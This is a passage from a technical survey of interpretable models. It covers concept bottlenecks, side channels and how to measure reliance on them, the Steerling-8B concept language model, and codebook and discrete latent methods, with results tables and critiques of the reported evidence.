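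Espinosa Zarlenga also does not resolve the safety objections. Leaked information can include accidental clues, such as the background of a photograph, and a model that relies on them may fail when the backgrounds change. Other neural networks have the same weakness, but people often choose a concept bottleneck to rule it out. A hospital that wants a radiologist's corrections to improve a diagnosis could reasonably accept benign leakage. If it has to show that the diagnosis depends only on the listed findings, it needs a model that doesn't leak, even if that model is less accurate.

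## Adding unnamed capacity beside the named factors

If the concept list is incomplete, a designer can send the missing information to the predictor through a separate, unnamed path, called a side channel, instead of letting it leak into the concept scores. A side channel can restore all the accuracy lost by relying on the concepts alone, but the concepts then no longer fully determine the answer, so a reader has to check how much they still affect it.

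### What a side channel adds and removes

Let *Z* stand for the values in the side channel. For a photograph *X*, a species *Y* and concepts *C*, the side channel reduces the information gap *I*(*X*;*Y*|*C*) to

$$I(X;Y|C,Z) = I(X;Y|C) - I(Z;Y|C)$$

Each bit of information about the species that *Z* adds to the concepts therefore removes one bit of unavoidable loss. *Z* may need very little capacity to do this. For example, if the concepts narrow each bird down to four equally likely species, a side channel with four possible values can supply the missing two bits.

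But the side channel isn't limited to those two bits. Eight binary units are enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and training only for accuracy doesn't favor the concepts over these codes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the model predicts the task without using its concepts, so correcting them has no effect.

In the invented model with six attributes and three species, the named attributes gave species A a total of 3, B 1 and C 2. If a side channel adds 4 to B, the model chooses B with a total of 5, although the named attributes favour A. If a user then deletes the striped chest, the only attribute in B's favour, B's total falls to 4 and the model still chooses B.

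### Concept embedding models

The simplest side channel is a set of unnamed units placed next to the named ones, a design known as a hybrid bottleneck. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) instead adds the extra capacity to the concepts themselves, by representing each one as a vector rather than a single score.

An image network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers. For each concept *i*, two small layers turn this list into two vectors, **c**<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> for the case where the concept is present and **c**<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> for the case where it is absent. A scoring layer, shared by all the concepts, takes both vectors and returns the probability *p<sub>i</sub>* that the concept is present. The model then mixes the vectors in that proportion:

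$$\hat{\mathbf{c}}_i = p_i\,\mathbf{c}_i^{+} + (1-p_i)\,\mathbf{c}_i^{-}$$

Finally, it joins the mixed vectors end to end and passes them to a linear predictor. Each vector in the bird model has 16 numbers, so the bottleneck for all 112 concepts has 1,792 numbers.

A user corrects a concept by changing its predicted probability. If the model gave "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and the user knows the wings are white, setting it to 1 replaces a mixture that was nine-tenths the "absent" vector with the "present" vector alone. To prepare the predictor for such changes, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time during training.

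Both vectors come from the photograph, so any extra information in them can survive a correction, unlike the information in a single leaky score. Espinosa Zarlenga later used this property to defend the design.

The table gives task accuracy in the 2022 experiments. In the face task, eight attributes define 256 classes but only six are named, so each combination of named attributes leaves four possible classes.

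| Task | Unrestricted network | Soft concept bottleneck | Hybrid bottleneck | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | 73.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Faces, 6 concepts | 26.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| Exclusive-or, 2 concepts | 99.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then trained both kinds of extended model on the bird data with a random 28 of the 112 concepts. The concept embedding model was 76.8% accurate, about a third of a percentage point less than with all 112, and the hybrid was 77.2% accurate. In their experiments with ordinary bottlenecks, accuracy depended much more on the number of labelled concepts.

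These results support the claim that extra capacity makes accuracy nearly independent of the concept list. They are weaker evidence that the model beats a black box, because the unrestricted network was trained without the concept labels and its 73.4% accuracy is low for this dataset. Koh and colleagues had already reached 80.1% with an ordinary joint bottleneck built on a different image network.

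If accuracy hardly changes when three-quarters of the concepts are removed, the remaining vectors must contain much more than their names describe. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found signs of this in the vectors for "white wings", which separated birds with white wings from birds without, but also clustered by species within each group. They also found that a linear classifier could predict the 84 omitted attributes from the vectors of the 28 named ones with an average accuracy of 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid.

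They interpret both findings as evidence that the vectors are meaningful, which is reasonable if "meaningful" means useful for recognising birds. But a reader who sees the label "white wings" cannot tell that the vector also helps identify beak shapes. Almudévar and colleagues make the same objection to single scores that carry extra information.

The paper measures interpretability with a concept alignment score, which groups photographs by their vectors for one concept and checks how uniform the true labels are within each group. On the birds, concept embeddings scored 86.1 and the hybrid scored 83.2, but the unrestricted network scored 82.1, higher than the soft concept bottleneck's 80.8. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that many attributes occur only in certain species, so a representation organised by species also groups the attributes well. A high score can therefore result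 from separating the species, so it isn't enough to show that a model is interpretable.

The two designs differ more clearly when users correct the concept values. Entering true values barely improved the hybrid but greatly improved the concept embedding model. A few false corrections also harmed the concept embedding model less than an ordinary bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to useful task information in the "wrong" vector. This protects users from their own mistakes, but only because the model's answer depends on more than the concept values they can see.

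### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra treat concept embeddings, hybrids and several other designs as versions of one model. For a photograph *x*, the probability of answer *y* is

$$p(y|x)=\sum_{c,z} p(c|x)\,p(z|x)\,p(y|c,z)$$

The encoder predicts the concept values *c* from the input *x* with probability *p*(*c*|*x*), a second network predicts the side-channel value *z* with probability *p*(*z*|*x*), and the predictor *p*(*y*|*c*,*z*) uses both to predict the output *y*. In a concept embedding model, *z* is the full set of "present" and "absent" vectors. In other models, it is a single score added to the concepts' total, or a choice among several learned rules.

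Writing the models this way allows a test in which Debot and Marra replace *p*(*z*|*x*) with a distribution *p*(*z*) that is the same for every photograph. The predictor still receives a value for *z*, but that value contains no information about the photograph, so only the concepts can make the answer differ between photographs. The fixed distribution can be an average over the training data, or the model can learn it.

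The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same when the side channel is switched off. With *y<sub>x</sub>* as the normal answer and *ȳ<sub>x</sub>* as the answer from the concepts alone:

$$\mathrm{SIS}=\Pr\big[y_x=\bar y_x\big]$$

A score of 60% means that the side channel changes four answers in ten. The estimate's precision depends on the size of the test set. For 1,000 examples, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus two points would require roughly 4,600 examples.

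The score also limits how much accuracy a side channel can add. The two modes can differ in correctness only on inputs where they give different answers, so

$$A_{\text{on}}-A_{\text{off}}\;\le\;1-\mathrm{SIS}$$

where *A* is accuracy with the side channel on or off. In the earlier bird experiment with 22 concepts, accuracy was 47.6% without unnamed units and 73.3% with 500 of them. If 47.6% is about the best those concepts allow, the larger model's SIS can't exceed 74%. No training method can make the model both that accurate and fully dependent on its concepts.

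A model's SIS can be high even when the concepts contribute nothing to its answers. If a model normally answers "young" for 80% of faces, but answers "young" for every face when its side channel is off, its SIS is 80%. The score is therefore most informative alongside the model's accuracy with the side channel off, especially in tasks with only two possible answers.

### Training a model to need its side channel less

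Debot and Marra also turned the comparison into a training penalty. The model maximises the sum, over the training examples, of

$$\log p(y|c,x)+\alpha\log p(c|x)-\beta\,D\big(p(y|c,x)\,\|\,\bar p(y|c)\big)$$

The first two terms reward correct answers and correct concepts. The third penalises the distance *D* between the probabilities with the side channel on and those with it off. Increasing β makes the model rely more on its concepts but usually lowers its accuracy somewhat.

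A penalty like this could push the unnamed information into the concept scores. To prevent that, Debot and Marra rounded the concepts to 0 or 1 and stopped the task loss from changing the concept encoder.

On the CelebA photographs, the models used facial attributes to predict whether the dataset labels a person as male, young or attractive. Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores, and the penalty raised them substantially. For a model with a linear predictor, the penalty lowered the best accuracy from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted many of the largest weights for "young" from unnamed units to attributes such as grey hair.

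Debot and Marra also found that models used side channels they didn't need. Models with neural predictors can solve MNIST-Addition from the two digits alone, but they still had low scores when trained only for accuracy. With the penalty, they stopped relying on the side channel and remained highly accurate. A low score therefore doesn't show that the concepts are insufficient, because the model may have learned another way to get the answer that was just as easy to learn.

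*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a simpler method, randomly switching off side-channel units during training. This slows the side channel's learning and gives the concepts more influence. The paper concludes that the switch-off rate controls how interpretable the model is, and that the rate can be lower when the concept list is complete. Debot and Marra tried randomly switching off the whole side channel. This raised the independence score only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, and their own penalty achieved larger gains.

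Responding well to corrections is a weaker requirement than independence from the side channel. Debot and Marra point out that a model can use its concepts heavily, and so benefit from corrections, while the side channel still supplies much of the answer. In their experiments, the penalty improved both the response to corrections and independence from the side channel.

### Interpretable variables and an interpretable predictor

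A model can be interpretable in the variables it uses, which Debot and Marra call representation interpretability, or in the rule that combines them, which they call functional interpretability. It can have either property without the other.

Suppose a linear predictor puts all its weight on one unnamed unit that encodes the species, and none on the concepts. The rule is easy to read, but nobody can interpret the unit it uses. By contrast, the user of a neural network that receives only named attributes knows every input the answer depends on, but can't follow how the network combines them.

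Readable rules can hide this difference. In the deep concept reasoner, one of the designs Debot and Marra studied, a neural network produces a new logical rule for each input, and the model applies that rule to the concepts. For an image with five concepts present, the rule might be "yes if all five are present". The network could also have produced "yes if the first is present", or simply "yes", and the answer would be the same. A reader can check that the rule fits the image but can't tell why the network produced that rule, and if the rule is simply "yes", the concepts play no part.

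The two properties can also conflict. A linear predictor can't combine concepts as some tasks require, such as the exclusive-or example, so an accurate model has to send the missing combinations through the side channel. The rule stays simple, but an unreadable network computes the combinations. A neural predictor can compute these combinations from the named concepts instead, which makes the variables interpretable but not the rule. Debot and Marra's improved rule-based predictor for MNIST-Addition had both properties, but it depended on having sufficient concepts, so it doesn't solve the problem when the list is incomplete.

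### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The largest test of named factors with a side channel is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), from the company Guide Labs. It compares language models of many sizes, trained with and without a layer of named concepts. The largest, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens within blocks of 64 instead of always writing the next one.

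For every position in a text, an ordinary language model computes a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers in a model of this design. An output layer then multiplies *h* by a set of weights *W<sub>y</sub>* to get a score for each possible token *y*. Madsen and colleagues put a concept module between the two. It divides the hidden state into three parts:

$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$$

The first part, *k̂*, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts. The second, *û*, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains of *h* after subtracting the other two. Since the output layer is linear, the score for each token divides in the same way:

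$$s_y=s_{\text{known}}+s_{\text{unknown}}+s_{\text{residual}}$$

Each term on the right is one of the three parts multiplied by *W<sub>y</sub>*, and the first two terms divide further into one contribution per concept, so a user can see exactly how much each concept added to a word's score. This doesn't make the transformer that computes *h* any less opaque, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that it does. Weight-sparse transformers, which have most of their internal connections removed, address that separate problem.

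Madsen and colleagues used a language model to tag millions of documents, then merged the tags into the 33,732 concepts. They then trained a classifier to label the whole training corpus, one short passage at a time. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted the words most characteristic of a concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people and 2.72 for names of similar but wrong concepts. The test covered a sample of the library, but it suggests that most names describe something people recognise.

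One loss trains the model to predict the labels, and another trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss. A third penalises linear dependence between the two groups. Training also switches the residual off at random to reduce the model's reliance on it. Later in training, Madsen and colleagues limited each position to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones.

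### Why the bottleneck is neither small nor strict

The module has 134,928 factors for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so it is about 33 times as wide as the layer it describes. Up to 160 factors can be active per token, compared with about five concepts per decision in the strictest image models. Of those 160, 128 have no names chosen in advance.

The residual removes the restriction. Because ε is defined as the difference between *h* and the two sums, adding all three parts gives back *h* exactly. Once the model is trained, its output layer therefore receives the same numbers as it would without the module. The division of each score is exact for the same reason, and it would remain exact even with badly chosen concepts, because the residual would absorb the error.

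Madsen and colleagues tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance, even though it still had more than 100,000 unnamed concepts. They judged the loss too large and kept the residual. This small experiment comes closer than any of the larger ones to measuring how much accuracy a real bottleneck takes away.

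Another of their tests shows that accuracy can stay the same while the concepts' names fit less well. For part of the training, the output layer receives the known concepts from the true labels instead of the model's predictions. Reducing the use of true labels to zero early in training did not change any measure of language ability. But a language model rated the match between each concept's name and the words that concept promotes at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when half the training still used true labels.

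### What a concept contribution of 0.876 means

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through the module by its concept contribution:

$$\frac{|s_{\text{known}}|+|s_{\text{unknown}}|}{|s_{\text{known}}|+|s_{\text{unknown}}|+|s_{\text{residual}}|}$$

The average concept contribution for Steerling-8B was 0.876 before instruction training and 0.893 after. This figure counts both known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction people can read. For example, if the known concepts add 1 to a token's score, the unknown ones add 6 and the residual adds 1, the contribution is 7/8, or 0.875, even though the known concepts supply only an eighth of the total.

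Opposing contributions can also inflate the measure. Suppose the known concepts add 10, the unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 2, for a total score of 3. The concept contribution is (10 + 9)/(10 + 9 + 2), or 0.90, although the known and unknown concepts together contribute a net 1 of the 3 points.

The penalty on dependence between known and unknown concepts doesn't solve this problem. As Debot and Marra argue for side channels in general, a side channel that is kept from repeating the concepts can still carry everything else that matters for the task. An experimenter could learn more from their test, which here would mean replacing the unknown concepts and the residual with fixed values and counting how often the model's most likely token stays the same.

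There is better evidence that the named concepts have some influence. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden states while the model wrote, and a language model rated how strongly the text expressed that concept on a scale from 0 to 2. After the first stage of training, the average rating across 72 random concepts was 0.03 without the added vector and 1.07 with it. About a third of the concepts never activated in the module, however strong the added vector. The researchers then trained the model to respond to such changes, and the average rose to 1.25. A user can therefore steer the text with many of the named concepts, but this doesn't show that the same concepts explain what the model writes when nobody intervenes.

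### The claim of a small, fixed offset

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept module shifts the way models improve with computation by a small, fixed amount, and that the cost doesn't grow with scale. They compared ordinary autoregressive models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, and trained both kinds with and without the module. For each of four compute budgets, they trained four to six sizes of model and estimated the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law through the four lowest losses:

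$$L^*(C)=a\,C^{\alpha_L}$$

Here *C* is the amount of computation, including the module's. A more negative exponent α<sub>L</sub> means faster improvement. A second power law describes how the best model size grows with computation. A separate fit estimates the loss floor, the lowest loss reachable with unlimited model size and data. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Models | Loss exponent | Model-size exponent | Loss floor |
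|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive, with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Taken literally, the loss exponents favour the concept models. Ten times as much computation lowers the loss of an autoregressive model by 13% without concepts and 15% with them. Because the exponents differ, the ratio of the concept model's loss to the ordinary model's falls by about 2% with every tenfold increase in computation, so the concept models would eventually reach a lower loss.

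Madsen and colleagues don't believe this either. They used the same concept library for every model, which increases a network of 9.2 million parameters to 82.8 million, but one of 5.7 billion to only 6.0 billion. The library is so large relative to the smallest models that their losses are unusually high, and the curve looks steeper because this effect shrinks as the models grow. This bias makes it hard to tell whether concept models also have a lasting disadvantage.

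The loss floors show the same difficulty. Both kinds of autoregressive model predict the same text, so both have the same lowest possible loss, which is the entropy of that text. But the fits put the floor at 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval for the floor runs from 0.14 to 2.47, which excludes very little.

The budgets for the ordinary and concept models overlap only from 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations, so the paired comparison covers a factor of ten in computation, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The ordinary models' budgets run from 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and the concept models' run from 10<sup>19</sup> to about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

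Steerling-8B, trained with 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, extends the comparison only for concept models. Its loss was 2.72. The fit with a loss floor had predicted 2.61 from the small models, and the simple power law had predicted 2.25. The first prediction is fairly good for such a long extrapolation, which shows that the loss of concept models is roughly predictable. Testing whether it stays close to the loss of ordinary models would require a second 8-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept module.

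The results rule out a large drop in performance at the sizes where both kinds of model exist. Because the residual passes on the whole hidden state, the results measure the effect of the extra parameters and training objectives. They can't be used to estimate how much performance a language model would lose if it had to work through named concepts alone.

### Steerling-8B against other models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%. Steerling-8B's average was 6.2 points, or about 11%, below theirs, close to the figure of about 10% that Madsen and colleagues give. They trained Steerling-8B with between a half and a sixteenth of the computation used for the other models, so it did well on these benchmarks for the computation it used.

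The gap was wider after instruction training. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about 26% lower in relative terms than the 45.4% mean for five other models.

Neither gap isolates the effect of the concepts, because the other models also differ in data, architecture and training. Madsen and colleagues trace some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses to causes unrelated to the concept module. Its first training corpus contained little mathematics and code, and the later part of that training run masked too much of the text. Correcting both raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 17 points to 46.4%. Training changes with effects this large could hide a considerable loss of accuracy from the concept module, or make a small loss look large.

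## What changes when the latent variables are discrete

The concepts in Steerling-8B have continuous weights, so a concept can be slightly or strongly present. A discrete variable gives a reader a finite list of values to inspect and stops the model from encoding information in small differences between scores. But it can lower accuracy because it loses gradations within each class, is harder to train, and may have too few classes for the task. In one experiment, adding codebooks reduced the accuracy of a language model with 410 million parameters to about that of an ordinary one with 160 million. In some models that predict how an environment changes, however, discrete variables work better than continuous ones.

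### Vector quantization

Vector quantization is the usual way to make a network's internal state discrete. The model learns a codebook of *K* vectors, *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>K</sub>*. When the encoder produces an activation *z*, the quantizer finds the nearest code,

$$s=\arg\min_k \lVert z-e_k\rVert$$

and passes *e<sub>s</sub>* to the next layer instead of *z*. Suppose the codes are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The activation (0.8, 0.3) lies at distances of 0.85, 0.36 and 1.06 from them, so the network continues with (1, 0). Later layers can't distinguish this activation from any other that is closest to (1, 0).

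This step blocks the gradients that train the encoder. A gradient measures how a tiny change in a number would change the loss, and a tiny change in *z* almost never changes which code is nearest. The gradient through this step is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the encoder learns nothing from it.

The straight-through estimator gets around this by ignoring the quantization step when it computes gradients. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, write it for a model that rounds a number *x*:

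$$x+\mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{round}(x)-x\big)$$

The stop-gradient function, sg, makes the training software treat the part in brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. When the network runs, the two *x* terms cancel and leave round(*x*). Only the first *x* contributes to the gradient, so the gradient passes through as if no rounding had happened.

The resulting gradient is approximate. Suppose a model rounds *x* to 0 or 1 and the ideal value is 0.7, so 1 is the better choice. Because 1 is still too high, the gradient pushes *x* down until it rounds to 0, then pushes it back up. With squared error and small steps, *x* keeps crossing 0.5, and the model uses 0, the worse value, about 30% of the time.

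One code from a codebook of 10,000 carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. If a layer instead adds up *k* different codes from a codebook of size *K*, it can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> of "*K* choose *k*" bits, where "*K* choose *k*" is the number of possible selections. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) compares several cases.

| What the layer passes on | Capacity (bits) |
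|---|---|
| 1 code from 10,000 | 13.3 |
| 8 codes from 10,000 | 91 |
| 100 codes from 10,000 | 804 |
| 1,024 numbers of 4 bits each | 4,096 |
| 1,024 numbers of 16 bits each | 16,384 |

Capacity grows faster if the model splits the activation into segments and gives each segment its own codebook, as in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026). Eight segments with 64 codes each require only 512 stored vectors but allow 64<sup>8</sup> combinations (about 280 trillion, or 48 bits). A reader could look up every code, but there are too many combinations to look up individually.

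### Codebook features

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to pretrained transformers. At each chosen site, the network replaces its activation with the sum of the *k* codes closest to it in angle. They then trained the whole network further so it could adapt to this restriction.

They first tested the method on a synthetic state machine with 100 numbered states. From each state, the machine moves to one of ten others with equal probability. The transformer sees the sequence 18, 00, 39 as the digits 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9, and has to learn which moves are possible. Each of its four layers has four attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and one MLP, which processes each position separately. The table shows how often the transformer made valid moves in the sequences it generated.

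| Sites with codebooks | Codes active per site | Codebook size | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 2,000 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 10,000 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 2,000 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 20,000 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 20,000 | 95.8% |

Adding codebooks only to the attention heads barely reduced accuracy, probably because the MLPs could still pass on continuous values. Adding them to the MLPs as well cut accuracy by a third. Using 128 codes per site restored most of the lost accuracy, but mainly by loosening the restriction. A selection of 128 codes from 20,000 can carry about 1,110 bits, over 80 times as much as one code from 10,000. It also leaves a reader with as many active codes to interpret as the MLP layer has neurons. Because codebook size also changed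 between rows, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of active codes.

The evidence that the codes are readable comes from the model with 63.7% valid transitions. Many of its codes corresponded to a single state. When one of these codes activated, it identified the state correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons at the same detection rate. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the MLP codes for one state with those for another, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to match the second state. These tests show that the codes affect the output, but they don't show that the more accurate model, with 128 codes per site, is equally readable.

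This one-code model had 20 codebooks with 10,000 codes each, but only 13,855 of the 200,000 codes, about 7%, activated on the test data. The MLP in the first layer used 11 codes, roughly one per digit, so it could transmit at most 3.5 bits. But starting with smaller codebooks reduced accuracy, which suggests that the spare codes help during training.

For their larger test, Tamkin and colleagues trained language models on Wikipedia articles.

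| Language model | Next-token accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.5% | 2.41 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.8% | 2.72 |
| 410 million, 8 codes per attention head | 46.7% | 2.74 |
| 410 million, 64 codes per attention head | 48.4% | 2.55 |
| 410 million, 100 codes per MLP | 42.5% | 3.03 |
| 410 million, 16 groups of 64 codes per MLP | 48.5% | 2.57 |

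Using eight codes per attention head reduced accuracy about as much as using a model 60% smaller. This restriction is still fairly loose, because the model has 3,072 active codes for every token, across 24 layers of 16 heads each, and its MLPs have no codebooks. On simple children's stories, by contrast, a one-layer model with 100 codes in its MLP was 59.5% accurate, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same stories.

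The codes also let users steer the text. Replacing all the active codes in the relevant heads with codes for football raised the share of generated passages that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

Some later language models use codebooks to add a training task instead of restricting the network. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, the model averages the hidden states of neighbouring tokens, quantizes the average, and learns to predict the codes of the next group. The paper reports that this improves language modelling. But the prediction module still takes continuous states as input, so the result doesn't show that a model can have a discrete bottleneck without losing performance. A related model in *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) predicts a weighted mixture of codes. This makes the prediction differentiable, but the weights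 can vary continuously, so the prediction is no longer strictly discrete.

### Three sources of lost accuracy

Discrete classes discard differences of degree among their members. Suppose a score between 0 and 1 gives the exact probability that a film review is positive, and all scores are equally common. The best possible log loss is 0.50. It rises to 0.56 if the model keeps only whether the score is above 0.5, to 0.52 with four equal levels, and to 0.51 with eight. Accuracy is 75% in every case. When a model combines several scores, accuracy can fall too, because a very strong score can no longer outweigh two weak ones that point the other way.

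The evidence on how much discreteness matters is mixed. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced the units of sparse autoencoders to be either 0 or 1. These autoencoders reconstructed the network's activations less accurately, but their features were easier to interpret. The binary autoencoders also had more uninterpretable features that were active very often, and continuous autoencoders did slightly better once the interpretability scores were adjusted for how often features activate. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction between its binary method and its baselines. That method also trains with an entropy objective that discourages features from being active too often, so the two papers don't test the same change.

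Tamkin and colleagues point out that a model with discrete codes can still represent how strong a feature is, either by using separate codes for mild and strong versions or by activating several codes at once. Either way, a reader has more codes to interpret.

Discrete models can also perform poorly because training fails to find a good solution, even when the codebook allows one. Tamkin and colleagues compared several ways of training models that have codebooks on their attention heads.

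| Training method | State machine, valid transitions | Wikipedia, next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from a trained network and adjust everything | 96.4% | 46.2% |
| Start from random weights | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Keep the trained network fixed and learn only the codebooks | 58.5% | 31.2% |

With the same kind of bottleneck, different training methods give different results. On the state machine, the first model shows that the codebooks can support almost full accuracy, so the much lower figures reflect training difficulties. The Wikipedia comparison is less clear because a network that starts from random weights also lacks the original model's training on a much larger collection of text.

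One common training failure is collapse, in which the model uses only a few codes. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) tries to prevent it by starting the codebook from clusters in the data, although Tamkin and colleagues found no benefit from doing this. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SC-JEPA*, use two entropy terms instead. If **p** is the list of probabilities that an input belongs to each code, their training loss includes

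$$\mathbb{E}[H(\mathbf p)]-H(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf p])$$

with an adjustable weight on each term. Lowering the first term makes the choice of code for each input more decisive. Raising the entropy in the second spreads the inputs over more codes. With equal weights, the whole expression is minus the mutual information between the input and the code, so minimising it makes the codes carry more information about the input.

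Finally, there may be too few classes. The capacity limits for small bottlenecks then apply, and better training can't help. This probably doesn't explain the drop to 63.7% on the state machine. To predict the second digit of the next state, the model needs to know the current state and the next state's first digit, which together have 686 combinations, far fewer than the 10,000 available codes. A more likely cause is difficulty in training, or the need for one code to represent everything a site passes on.

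### Why discrete states can help world models

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions, so the agent can plan by simulating them. DreamerV1, the first of the well-known Dreamer agents, had a continuous latent state. DreamerV2 and V3 use a discrete one in one-hot format, a list with a 1 marking the class and 0 everywhere else. According to Scannell and colleagues, this change improved performance significantly.

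One proposed reason is that discrete states stop small errors from building up. If a continuous model is off by 0.1 in the same direction at every step, it is off by 1 after ten steps. If the valid states are whole numbers and the model rounds after every step, each error of 0.1 disappears. A larger error can still move the model to the wrong state.

Discrete states also let the model represent several possible futures. Suppose a ball hits a post and is equally likely to end up at −1 or +1. A model that makes one continuous prediction and minimises squared error will predict 0, where the ball never ends up. A model that classifies the next state can give each outcome a probability of 50%. Scannell and colleagues add that training by classification takes uncertainty into account and may be more efficient.

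The comparison between agents is less favourable to discrete states. TD-MPC2, which has a continuous latent state, clearly outperforms DreamerV3 at continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints. But the agents also differ in other ways. For example, only DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations.

Scannell and colleagues therefore built a discrete world model that doesn't reconstruct observations. It places codes on a fixed grid, which avoids having to learn a codebook. For a channel with *L* levels, the quantizer computes

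$$\mathrm{round}\big(\lfloor L/2\rfloor\cdot\tanh(x)\big)$$

With five levels, the possible values are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If tanh(*x*) is 0.6, the result is round(1.2), or 1. These codes keep similar values close together, unlike one-hot codes, which are all equally far apart.

In one set of experiments, discrete states trained by classification worked better than continuous states trained by regression, and grid codes worked better than one-hot codes. The complete agent was competitive with TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. Some of the benefit may come from the classification loss rather than discreteness.

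The model combines a channel with five levels and one with three, which gives 15 codes for each latent dimension. With 100 dimensions, the state could carry up to 391 bits. Discreteness helps here even though there are far too many possible states to list, so these results don't show that a small number of classes is enough.

He and colleagues use a codebook to stabilise a model that predicts failures in industrial plants and computer servers. The model learns by predicting the latent representation of the next stretch of sensor data. Without a constraint, the encoder can make this task trivial by giving every input the same representation. Their soft codebook represents each input as a weighted average of learned codes, and they derive conditions under which the representations can't all become identical. The method performed well on five real-world datasets, but it also makes predictions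 at two time scales, so these results don't isolate the codebook's contribution.

### Choosing one of a few readable rules

A model can also make a discrete choice between rules. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, give a concept bottleneck several readable formulas, which they call experts. Lead author Francesco De Santis is not the Antonio De Santis who led the work on mechanistic bottlenecks. The encoder predicts the concepts *c* from the input *x*, and a separate network, the selector, chooses formula *m*:

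$$p(y|x)=\sum_c p(c|x)\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(m|x)\,p(y|c,t_m)$$

Here *t<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th formula. In the linear version, each formula computes a weighted sum of concepts for every class. The predictor receives hard concept values when the concepts are binary, and learns from the true labels, which limits leakage through the concepts. The table shows results for one to five linear formulas.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Unrestricted network |
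|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts (accuracy) | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Animals, 9 concepts (accuracy) | 74.2% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| Birds, 112 concepts (accuracy) | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Birds, 7 attribute groups (accuracy) | 54.6% | 68.4% | 68.5% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 81.5% | 85.5% | 85.7% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 87.6% |
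| Handwritten arithmetic (mean error) | 8.54 | 5.94 | 3.50 | 2.74 | 2.52 | 2.12 |
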